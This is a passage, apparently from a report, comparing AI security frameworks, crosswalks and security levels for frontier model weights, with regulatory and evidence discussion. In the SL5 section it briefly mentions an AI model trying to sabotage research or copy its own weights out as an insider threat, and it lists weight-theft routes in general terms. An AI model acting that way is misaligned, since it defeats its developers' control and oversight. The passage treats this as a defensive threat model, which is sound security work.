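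The lack of figures on coder agreement also limits what Ogbanufe and Agrawal's study can show about ATLAS and the OWASP list. They found "substantial but uneven alignment". Apart from the gap in covering attackers' preparations, the fit was poor for some weaknesses specific to one type of data, and the ATLAS cases contained few examples of some OWASP categories. Those categories could be less common in practice, or victims could report them less often. A second coder might also have put some of the 52 cases in different categories.

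Testing agreement on the OWASP crosswalk would take little work. Two experts could each map the ten LLM entries to the NIST subcategories without seeing the existing file, and the project could publish their kappa beside the result. Users would then know to read the original text for entries with low agreement, some of which might themselves be unclear. Scarfone and colleagues note that mapping often exposes ambiguous wording and duplication, which publishers can fix in the next edition.

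### From a mapped row to compliance

A sound crosswalk is a good index. An engineer who knows the OWASP list can use the crosswalk to find the passages an auditor will ask about, and a company adopting a second framework can see which of its existing records it might reuse. A crosswalk can also reveal omissions, so if it shows nothing on data poisoning in the framework a company follows, someone should check whether another document or control covers that risk.

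A crosswalk row that matches prompt injection with Article 15 only helps a company find the article. To show that it complies, the company has to establish facts that no crosswalk contains: that the article applies to its system, that it has a suitable control, and that the control works well enough to satisfy the article.

With OWASP's web application, an index can easily turn into a score. A user selects the frameworks their organization implements, and OWASP says the application shows the organization's coverage and gaps in 60 seconds. A user who selects ISO/IEC 42001 could get credit for addressing prompt injection without ever having tested a chatbot. OWASP labels such results "Self-Assessed" and unvalidated.

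Users can reach the top tier, "Tool-Validated", by uploading evidence for at least 20 of the 41 entries in version 2.0, so an organization could earn the label with no evidence for the other 21. Acceptable evidence includes compliance reports as well as the results of test attacks. The project's own script generates compliance reports from the crosswalk's data without examining the user's system. A customer shown one of these scores should ask which entries have test results and whether prompt injection is one of them.

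## Why the lists multiply and attempts to consolidate them

Crosswalks need more upkeep because publishers keep adding documents to connect. The clearest example is OWASP, a foundation that now offers at least ten documents on AI security.

### OWASP's documents

OWASP has two flagship AI projects, according to the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*. The AI Exchange is a single long guide to threats and controls for every kind of AI. The GenAI Security Project, which produces the LLM list, publishes a growing collection of documents on generative AI. In December 2025 it added a Top 10 for agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2025).

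OWASP is also testing a list for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Obot's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* treats the three lists as layers. The LLM list covers what a model produces from its input, the agent list covers what an agent does with its autonomy, and the MCP list covers the connection to tools. Testers and auditors can use OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), which contains 191 requirements.

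| OWASP document | Latest version | Purpose | Maintained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Exchange | Continuous edits since 2022 | Reference guide for all AI | Yes |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | August 2026 | Awareness of risks in LLM applications | Yes |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | December 2025 | Awareness of risks from agents | Yes |
| MCP Top 10 | 2025 beta | Awareness of risks in connections to tools | Yes, in pilot testing |
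| Machine Learning Security Top 10 | 2023 draft | Awareness of risks in machine learning generally | Probably not |
| GenAI data security guide | March 2026 | Risks to data in generative AI | Yes |
| AISVS | Version 1.0 | Requirements for testing and audits | Yes, next version in progress |
| AI Testing Guide | 2025 | Methods for testing AI systems | Unclear |
| AI Vulnerability Scoring System | Version 0.8 | Rating the severity of weaknesses | Yes, in community review |
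| Agent Control Standard | Donated to OWASP in 2026 | Enforcing limits on agents while they run | Yes |

The machine learning list has been neglected but remains in use. OWASP still labels it a draft that changes frequently, but an unsigned web overview titled *OWASP* lists it as dormant. Ecosyste.ms' *OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10 Project* counted 49 open issues at its last check. FINOS's *OWASP ML Security Top 10*, part of an AI governance framework for the financial industry, links to four of the draft's 2023 entries.

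### Cisco's framework and the new documents of 2026

Cisco's framework is much broader than any of the OWASP Top 10 lists. Chang and colleagues divide it into 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Twenty-five of the subtechniques are kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech, profanity and unauthorized legal advice. Security lists usually leave these out, but Chang and colleagues include them because attackers may use prompt injection to make a model produce them.

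Cisco also rated its framework and others on seven dimensions, including content safety, multi-agent systems and "unified integration". Cisco's framework received a "Yes" on all seven, while ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and the OWASP lists received one "Yes" each. The dimensions closely follow Cisco's own design goals, so this result was almost guaranteed. The framework's codes were also inconsistent at release, with OB-005 meaning "System Manipulation" in the main text and "Persistence" in the appendix.

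More documents followed in 2026. In May the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft security standard for the AI Act. In October ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on threats to AI systems. SANS Institute's *The AI Security Decisions No One Has Benchmarked Yet* (2026) is about the AI Defense Matrix, the framework behind Zeltser and Yu's survey. Poireault's *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus* (2026) reported the launch of RAID-AI, and Farinha's *AppSec Core* (2026) presented a model of the security work that software engineers do.

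| Document | Publisher | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | MITRE | Monthly releases | Catalogue of attacker techniques |
| Taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | NIST | 2025, new draft in November 2026 | Common terms |
| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance | 2025, updated in 2026 | Controls for audits |
| Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework | Cisco | December 2025 | Taxonomy of attacks and harmful content |
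| prEN 18282 | CEN and CENELEC | Draft of May 2026 | Requirements for high-risk systems |
| AI Defense Matrix | Zeltser and Yu | In use by July 2026 | Grid for finding missing controls |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC | October 2026 | Guidance on threats |
| RAID-AI | Karimi and Govindarajulu | October 2026 | Self-assessment for ransomware attacks on AI |
| AppSec Core | Farinha | November 2026 | Model of secure software development |

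### Reasons for publishing another document

Publishers usually say they are filling a gap. AISVS's *Preface*, for example, states that the standard "fills the gap that none of them cover". Often the gap involves a new kind of system. OWASP justifies its MCP list by citing a "new class of vulnerabilities and attack surfaces", and Chang and colleagues argue that older frameworks miss or underrepresent threats to agents that work together.

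Farinha's evidence suggests that many of the new lists apply existing controls to new systems. AppSec Core sorts secure development into ten domains, which Farinha took from an existing manual and compared with 31 outside sources, ten of them about AI. None of these sources required a new domain. The risks in the MCP documents, including permissions that grow over time, mostly fit under existing headings such as identity and access.

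The test was fairly easy to pass, however, because almost anything fits into ten domains that cover most of secure development. The results also fell short of one of Farinha's targets, which was for at least 70 percent of items from five of the AI sources, including ATLAS and the LLM list, to match an existing element by text similarity. The figure was 66 percent. Several language models and then Farinha reviewed the remaining items and concluded that they fit too.

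The lists also multiply because readers need different things. A developer can learn in a minute what "excessive agency" means, but an auditor needs something to check, such as the AISVS requirement to "verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule". OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends the LLM list for quick awareness, AISVS for audits and its own guide for a full treatment. This is a good reason to have a risk list, a set of requirements and a reference guide, but it doesn't explain why developers need three separate Top 10 lists. *Framework Mapping and Comparison* compares the 30 entries of those lists and finds overlaps where the same weakness appears in different forms in a model, an agent and the protocol.

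Lists also multiply because people who want a slightly different framework can publish their own long before they could persuade a committee to change an existing one. Behnaz Karimi developed RAID-AI over two years with help from Yuvaraj Govindarajulu, while an international committee spent four years on ISO/IEC 27090. Anyone can use RAID-AI online for free. Users rate their own controls from zero to five, and the tool doesn't check their answers. RAID-AI also came with mappings to five other frameworks, which someone now has to maintain. Karimi is also one of the leaders of the OWASP AI Exchange, whose *AI Exchange Charter* includes simplifying the field among its goals.

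Finally, a widely used vocabulary is good publicity for its owner. Publishers rarely give this as a reason for writing a document, but some openly want the attention. Rob van der Veer, who founded the OWASP AI Exchange and helped write the draft European standard, told OWASP's board in *OWASP's role in standardization* (2025) that an upcoming milestone for the draft would be "a great moment for OWASP to shine". He proposed a press release presenting OWASP as a leader in pragmatic standards, and argued that practitioners make standards more practical and fair. The AI Exchange also offers sponsors visibility in return for their support.

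Vendors benefit when a list draws attention to the problem they solve. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, said in OWASP's announcement of the 2026 LLM list that the high rank of excessive agency "tells enterprises where to start". He also said that expert opinion and incident data agree most clearly on this risk, so the ranking may be correct as well as good for Zenity's business.

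### Excessive permissions in four documents

The customer-support chatbot from the earlier examples can open any customer's record and issue refunds on its own. Four of the documents would classify this problem differently.

| Document | Relevant entries | Basis of the division |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list | Excessive Agency (LLM03) | One entry for too many functions, too many permissions or too much independence |
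| OWASP MCP list | Privilege Escalation via Scope Creep (MCP02), Insufficient Authentication & Authorization (MCP07) | Permissions that expand, and missing checks on identity and access |
| Cisco's framework | Action-Space and Integration Abuse (OB-012), Privilege Compromise (OB-014) | The attacker's goal |
| AISVS | Chapters on access control, agents and MCP | The part of the system to test |

Some of these differences are only in wording. An engineer who read about "excessive capabilities" in the MCP list or "insufficient access controls" in Cisco's framework would probably fix the chatbot the same way, by letting it open only the record of the customer who wrote to it.

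Scope creep is a substantive distinction because it concerns how permissions grow over time. Suppose a manager gives the chatbot access to supplier payments for a week to clear a backlog, and nobody revokes the access afterward. A check at launch would have found nothing wrong. The company needs expiring permissions and regular reviews as well as a careful initial setup.

Missing identity checks are also a separate problem. If the refund tool doesn't verify who is calling it, another program can order a refund even when the chatbot's own permissions are right, so restricting the chatbot wouldn't help.

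How independently an AI system can act is also separate from what it has permission to use. A chatbot may need access to the refund tool and still have to wait for a person's approval before using it. The LLM list covers too much independence under excessive agency, but an ordinary review of access rights could miss it.

Cisco's objectives also assume an attacker. If the chatbot refunds the wrong customer by mistake, there is no attacker, but its broad permissions still make the mistake more expensive. ISO/IEC 27090 has a similar limitation. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026) notes that the standard largely disregards accidents and design flaws. Anyone who merged the four documents into one "access control" entry would have to preserve these distinctions in the text below it.

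### The AI Exchange and two formal standards

The OWASP AI Exchange, the most ambitious attempt at consolidation, cites "complexity, inconsistency, fragmentation and incompleteness" in existing guidance and tries to put everything into one coherent resource. Anyone may copy the text without credit, so other publishers can adopt it. The guide has grown from over 200 pages in spring 2025 to 384.

Its main achievement is its influence on formal standards. The project contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and another 70 to the draft European standard, for which EU member states elected van der Veer co-editor. Page counts are a poor measure of this influence, because the European draft is only about 55 pages long and the committee must have condensed or dropped some of the contribution.

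ISO/IEC 27090 provides about a page of guidance on each of at least a dozen threats. The European standard could matter more, because if the EU accepts it, suppliers who follow it could benefit from the AI Act's presumption of compliance. That would give them a strong reason to prioritize it over the other documents.

So far, the AI Exchange has added to the number of documents, both by being a new one and by contributing to two new standards. No publisher appears to have withdrawn a list because of it, and its *AI Security References* still lists about a dozen other overviews of threats. But the text it shares with the two standards should make all three more alike, so someone who has learned one will find the others easier.

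### OpenCRE and the AI Defense Matrix

OpenCRE takes a more modest approach and catalogues existing advice instead of writing its own, so it doesn't add a competing list. It gives each common security requirement a permanent identifier and links sections of different standards to it. A developer can look up one requirement and find the sections of several standards that cover it.

OpenCRE is the best-established attempt to connect the standards, but its catalogue is incomplete. On November 6, 2026, Farinha found that it included only 14 of the 31 sources used to check AppSec Core, some of them in other editions. Its links also don't record how closely a standard matches a requirement. Farinha needed that information and a fixed set of elements, and so made another attempt, AppSec Core, instead of using OpenCRE.

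AppSec Core has some experimental support. When Farinha gave a coding agent security requirements from AppSec Core and its manual, the agent's code passed 93.0 percent of security tests, up from 77.4 percent. Farinha reports no comparison with an agent that received the original standards, so the experiment does not show that merging them helped. On a second benchmark, 65 percent of solutions were both correct and secure with an ordinary prompt, compared with 86 percent with Farinha's requirements and 85 percent with a prompt that warned of every weakness in advance. The benefit may come mostly from telling the model which weaknesses to avoid.

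Farinha also withdrew an earlier result, which found that automated links between AppSec Core and one outside source agreed with that source's own references 100 percent of the time. The measure counted any shared domain as agreement, and each item had links to about half of the ten domains. When Farinha shuffled the pairs at random, they still agreed 98.2 percent of the time.

The AI Defense Matrix is a grid with eight kinds of AI asset as rows and the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework as columns. A security leader goes through the 48 cells and asks whether the company has a control for each. Zeltser told the SANS Institute that it was impossible to tell on a trade show floor which products matched controls that companies need. Vendors can use the same grid to show what their product covers.

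Zeltser and Yu reused NIST's six functions in their matrix, so many managers will already know half of its vocabulary. They also mapped it to nine other frameworks, so a manager could get an overview without reading all nine. Engineers still need the underlying documents, because the matrix's cells don't include instructions for building controls. The matrix didn't replace any other framework, and it added one document and nine mappings to the existing ones.

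### The case for several lists

Those who favor keeping several lists argue that agreeing on one too early can lock in a mistaken picture of the threats. The European draft gives this argument some support. Its main chapter on protective measures follows five kinds of attack named in the AI Act: data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs that cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. EU negotiators settled the Act in late 2023, before companies widely used AI agents. The draft covers these five kinds of attack in about 11 pages and threats specific to generative AI in about one. The section on inputs that cause mistakes may also apply to prompt injection, but no heading mentions agents or their permissions.

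Publishing standards faster could make such problems last longer. To meet demand, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let AI standards skip the final vote after a positive consultation. Comments from the consultation would then not be addressed until the next version. If the security draft takes this route, companies may have to follow a first edition with gaps that reviewers had already pointed out.

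An informal list is easier to correct, as OWASP's reordering of the LLM list shows. Publishers also use different evidence. MITRE draws on real attacks and demonstrations, while Cisco tries to anticipate future attacks. OWASP now compares expert opinion with incident records, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the two agree closely on sensitive information disclosure but not on prompt injection. With only one list, readers would have more trouble noticing where its method fails.

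This benefit depends on the lists being independent, and many are not. They cite each other and share contributors. Karimi, for example, worked on both RAID-AI and the AI Exchange. Farinha concedes that agreement between documents from the same publisher is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated ones, so ten OWASP documents that agree do not amount to ten independent sources.

### The cost of overlap

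Nobody appears to have measured the extra work that overlapping lists cause. Farinha describes engineers reading several standards, working out how they fit together, and doing it again for the next change. Bhagyashree, writing for the security company Akto, says that people often confuse OWASP's AI projects with one another.

The best available numbers on the overlap come from Farinha's mapping of 20 technical sources to 75 security objectives. The typical objective appeared in six sources, while the objective of checking the risks of third-party software components appeared in 15. The mapping found 444 matches between an objective and a source, covering 73 of the 75 objectives.

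If documenting an objective took half an hour, a company would spend 222 hours documenting every objective separately for each source that includes it, but 36.5 hours documenting each objective once. The difference overstates the time a company could save, because no company has to follow all 20 sources, and sources that share an objective may still require different evidence.

A company that is free to choose can avoid most of this work by picking one framework and ignoring the others. Gistline, the hypothetical 40-person supplier, has less choice. If a bank asks about the OWASP list, an insurer about AISVS and a government agency about SP 800-53, Gistline may have to describe the same limit on the summarizer's permissions three times.

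## Security levels for frontier model weights compared with enterprise frameworks

Gistline licenses its language model from a larger developer, so the developer, not Gistline, holds the model weights. Most of the overlapping lists offer little guidance on protecting them. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot get the copy back. If Gistline's support chatbot leaks ten customers' records, that leak is also permanent, but Gistline can restrict the chatbot before it leaks more.

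*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. At least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. Governments may also want the weights for military or economic reasons, so developers may have to defend against intelligence agencies.

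OWASP's first LLM list, from 2023, included Model Theft as LLM10. The entry covered break-ins that copy the weights and also model extraction, in which an attacker sends a model many questions and trains an imitation on the answers. The 2025 edition dropped Model Theft and moved extraction into Unbounded Consumption. Neither that edition nor the 2026 list has an entry for break-ins, which suits most of the list's readers, because they build on someone else's model. Unbounded Consumption also took over the number LLM10 in 2025, so a crosswalk based on the 2023 list can point to the wrong entry.

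### RAND's attackers and five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, grouped into nine categories. Only five are specific to AI, such as model extraction and prompts that trick a model into running code. The other 33 could work against any organization with valuable data. They include cracking passwords, bribing an employee, getting an accomplice hired, and picking up electromagnetic signals that leak from equipment. RAND left out poisoned training data and most prompt injection because neither is a likely step toward stealing weights. Its security levels therefore hardly address prompt injection, the top risk on OWASP's list.

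The experts rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each of five groups of attackers was to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company. RAND generally placed the defense against a method at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method, but adjusted the levels in further discussions with the experts. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weakest groups and higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a company that worries only about criminals might never consider them.

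| Level | Attacker it should stop | Sample control | Existing standard it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor authentication | Lowest stage of a US government model for network security |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops | NIST's Secure Software Development Framework |
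| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard | NIST SP 800-171 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limit on how fast data can leave | FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for the weights | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence |

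Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because the strongest attackers know of many software flaws that nobody else has found.

The SL4 limit on output works because weights are very large and the text a model writes is not. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, an intruder could copy them in

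(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8) / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds

or about 27 minutes. If the hardware lets out only 1 megabyte per second, the same copy takes 23 days, which gives the security team much more time to notice. Some of the experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt normal work.

A limit on output also can't protect small secrets, such as an idea for training models more efficiently, which an employee could pass on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes five parallel levels for this kind of knowledge and identifies 44 ways to steal it.

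The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but not on the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. The upper levels are therefore informed estimates of what should work, with no public record of systems that have withstood such attacks.

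### A draft standard for the fifth level

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its participants include decision-makers at AI companies, data center operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), sets out defenses against an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

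Most of the draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, whose controls often contain blanks for an organization to fill in. One control requires access vestibules (pairs of interlocking doors that stop people from slipping in behind someone else) at locations the organization chooses. The draft specifies every entrance and exit of the hardened areas where staff may work with protected information. Another control requires two people to approve certain privileged actions, and the draft applies it mainly to operations on the weights.

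SP 800-53 did not contain everything the drafters needed, so for building construction Thiergart and colleagues turned to the US intelligence community's rules for secure rooms, which cover soundproofing and shielding against radio signals. This version is only part of a standard because they limited it to measures that take years to prepare. They plan to map the rest of the standard to Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for cloud services that handle secret information. An online draft, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, already uses that level as its starting point and adds new controls.

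Some of the requirements may be impractical. The draft requires each store of weights to stay in a single building and any transfer above the bandwidth limit to be made on encrypted physical media. This might prevent developers from training one model across several distant sites. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether a private company can vet its staff well enough and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who also worked on RAND's original report, proposes a national effort to reach that level.

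NIST's own AI overlays, a project it has renamed Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, will also cover model weights, among other components. But the outline for predictive AI that NIST (2026) published in January assumes a "moderate"-impact system, while the SL5 draft starts from a baseline that already includes FedRAMP High. Two overlays can therefore include the same SP 800-53 control but require very different levels of protection.

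### What the developers commit to

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ties its security plans to what a model can do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current in early December, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

| The model can | Anthropic's own security plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
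|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Current ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research projects, and logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders up to the chief executive |

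ASL-3 is the third of Anthropic's safety levels. In plans from 2024, reproduced on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described requiring more than one person to approve temporary access to the weights, and using fake weights as bait for intruders.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and now writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic reasons that if careful companies paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This reasoning applies better to pausing than to weight security, since a company can improve its own security without waiting for its competitors. Still, the higher security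 levels slow down research, so a developer that adopted them alone could fall behind.

Anthropic had already narrowed its protection against insiders in May 2025, when it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. Before that, the standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Other changes have made the policy stricter. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, and if a model reaches the threshold for automated research, at least one disinterested outside expert must review them. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, has been able to request outside reviews, and the reviewers have needed its approval. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the explicit mention of SL4 and the recommendation to guard against insiders as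 senior as the chief executive.

The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels directly. It recommends SL2 for models that could help with biological attacks and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, ties safeguards to its own "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds and does not use RAND's numbering.

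Outsiders can compare these promises, but not the developers' actual security. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a leader of the SL5 Task Force could give only a personal estimate of the developers' current levels, because no public source states them. Outside scrutiny is increasing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which Amodei heads, has begun working with embedded evaluators who have access similar to employees', and calls for laws on testing and auditing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. None of these measures guarantees that skilled testers will try to steal the weights and report the result.

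### Requirements in California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The framework must also explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards. The law sets no minimum level of security, but a company must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

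SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but theft of the weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. Espionage that caused neither would not meet that part of the definition.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity", as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The EU's code of practice sets out one way to comply. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls it a minimum standard of practice that could influence expectations worldwide.

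Under the code, a developer sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers it expects. This requirement is close to SL3, though a developer that expects foreign intelligence agencies to target it would have to aim higher. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists measures that follow from the goal, including protecting unreleased parameters, preventing unauthorized network access and guarding against insiders. Developers describe their measures in a report to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can examine them.

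The code exempts a model from its security commitment if the weights of a more capable model are already free to download. This is sensible, because an attacker would gain little by stealing the weaker model. It also means that a single public release can end the commitment for many models.

### Where the two families meet

| | Enterprise AI frameworks | Security levels for weights |
|---|---|---|
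| Asset | An AI application, its data and its permissions | The model weights |
| Assumed attacker | Often unstated, or anyone who can reach the application | Stated for each level, up to a state's top-priority operation |
| Unit | A risk, technique, control or management requirement | A level, which combines dozens of controls |
| Verifier | The company, a customer, an auditor or a certification body | Mostly the developer, with some outside reviewers and regulators |
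| Evidence of success | Certificates, audit records and attack success rates | Expert judgment and simulated break-ins |

Access control is the clearest overlap. Limiting which records the support chatbot can open and limiting who can read the weights both follow the principle of least privilege, which appears in ordinary control catalogues and at SL1. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to take it. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. The SL3 software interface eases the conflict by letting researchers use a model without being able to copy its weights easily.

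Both families also address the supply chain. Under the enterprise frameworks, a company building a chatbot would mainly check its model files and software libraries. At SL3, a developer has to monitor its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners, and at SL5 it should use only software and hardware that it makes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. Thiergart and colleagues also treat training data as part of the supply chain, so the SL5 draft covers data poisoning, which OWASP lists but RAND left out.

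Insiders are harder to deal with when a state is involved. Ordinary companies worry about disgruntled employees, but a state can also threaten loyal ones or get its own agents hired. The SL5 draft therefore sets out five tiers of vetting and requires at least two people with the highest clearance to be present in the hardened areas. Thiergart and colleagues also count an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as an insider, though they have not yet written measures specifically for this threat. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly discusses weight security as one of the barriers to misconduct by the company's own models.

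### Where a crosswalk would mislead

Suppose a developer has certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, and a crosswalk links both standards to protecting model weights. The link is reasonable, but the auditors have not tested whether an engineer would accept a bribe or searched the data center's hardware for unknown flaws, so the certificates provide almost no evidence that the developer meets SL4. Anthropic's 2024 plans gave ISO/IEC 27001 about the right emphasis by making alignment with it part of just one of 17 security measures.

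Treating FedRAMP High as equivalent to SL4 would be misleading. RAND includes FedRAMP High compliance in SL4, so a company at SL4 should also meet FedRAMP High. But compliance is only one of about 40 measures that SL4 adds to the three levels below it, so a company can meet FedRAMP High without reaching SL4.

SL3 covers insiders in general, while Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3. A buyer who treated the two as equal because of their similar names would assume protection that Anthropic had expressly declined to promise.

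Averages and coverage scores are especially misleading for weights, because each of the nine categories of attack can be a separate route to the same file. If a developer had excellent defenses in eight categories and none in the ninth, its coverage would be 89 percent and the weights would still be easy to steal. Even strong defenses in every category leave considerable risk. If each had a 95 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all nine would hold is

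0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63

so an attacker who tried one route in each category would have a 37 percent chance of getting in.

Testing can't fully settle the matter either. The law firm could try 200 hidden instructions on Gistline's service, but no hired team can reproduce a state's stock of secret software flaws or its ability to plant employees. The absence of detected intrusions is weak evidence, since advanced intruders often go unnoticed for years. RAND recommends red teams with experience of intelligence agencies, which can find weaknesses but can't show that none remain.

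### Separate levels or existing catalogues

The main argument for separate levels is that a theft can harm the public as well as the developer. General frameworks such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework increasingly let each organization decide how much security it needs. RAND considers this reasonable, perhaps even beneficial, when the organization is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being. But a developer of frontier models might accept a risk that suits its shareholders and endangers millions of other people. Levels defined by the attackers they are meant to stop give governments and customers a way to argue that SL2 is too low for a particular model. They also make it harder for a company to describe routine precautions as protection against states.

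One argument for using existing catalogues is that 33 of the 38 ways to steal weights are not specific to AI, so decades of work on passwords, locks and background checks still apply. Thiergart and colleagues chose SP 800-53 because high-security organizations already use and trust it, and because an overlay shows only what is new. IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* describes an approach based on the NIST AI RMF's functions as the most ready to adopt. A completely new framework would also need its own auditors, training and crosswalks.

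The SL5 draft largely reconciles these positions by taking its definition of the attacker from RAND and most of the wording of its controls from NIST. The attacker has to be chosen first, because NIST's controls leave blanks to fill in, and a developer that starts with them can pick values that match the security it already has. For most frontier models, the developer still decides which attacker to defend against.

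## Whether earlier cybersecurity standards reduced breaches

The security levels for model weights are too new to have a track record, but ordinary companies have followed cybersecurity standards for decades. If those standards prevented breaches, there would be more reason to expect the same of AI security frameworks. The payment-card figures can't show whether they did, because they mostly measure compliance and flaws in code. Britain has insurance data on a much simpler standard, and researchers have compared companies that use different security controls.

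### Cyber Essentials

The British government launched Cyber Essentials, a certificate for five basic technical controls, in 2014. In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) traces it to a series of attacks on large organizations. The NCSC's forerunner investigated the attacks and judged that one or more of the five controls would have stopped them from progressing.

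The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran Cyber Essentials with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) until a reorganization in 2026. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) lists the scheme's controls as firewalls, secure configuration, limits on user accounts, malware protection, and security updates. They target common, unsophisticated attacks, which the NCSC compares to "a thief trying your front door to see if it's unlocked". For the basic certificate, a company fills in a questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an outside assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the company's systems. Both certificates last a year.

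Few UK companies take part in Cyber Essentials. DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) counts 46,245 basic certificates and 15,185 Plus certificates in the year to June 2026. Plus holders also have the basic certificate, so the number of basic certificates is closer to the number of certified organizations than the two combined. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of the basic certificates were renewals. It also reports that the UK has about 5.7 million small and medium-sized businesses, which puts take-up among them below 1 percent. Most of those businesses have no employees, however. CyberSmart, a security company, counts only the 1.4 million that do and gets 3.3 percent.

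In 2023 about 31 percent of companies with at least 250 staff were certified, compared with 0.2 percent of those with fewer than ten. The government announced a 75 percent discount in November to attract smaller firms (DCMS, *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands*, 2026). These firms now pay between £80 and £125 plus tax.

### The 92 percent figure

The government's main evidence for Cyber Essentials is that certified organizations are 92 percent less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. Clark, then cybersecurity minister, said in the October 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that the government had always believed the scheme improves security and "we can now prove that it does." The official web page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, gives the figure right after saying that the scheme helps protect against "almost all cyber threats."

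NCSC (2022) gave an earlier figure of 60 percent for small and medium-sized firms, and the agency's review for the following year gave 80 percent. IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the NCSC, published the 92 percent figure in September 2024 in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024).

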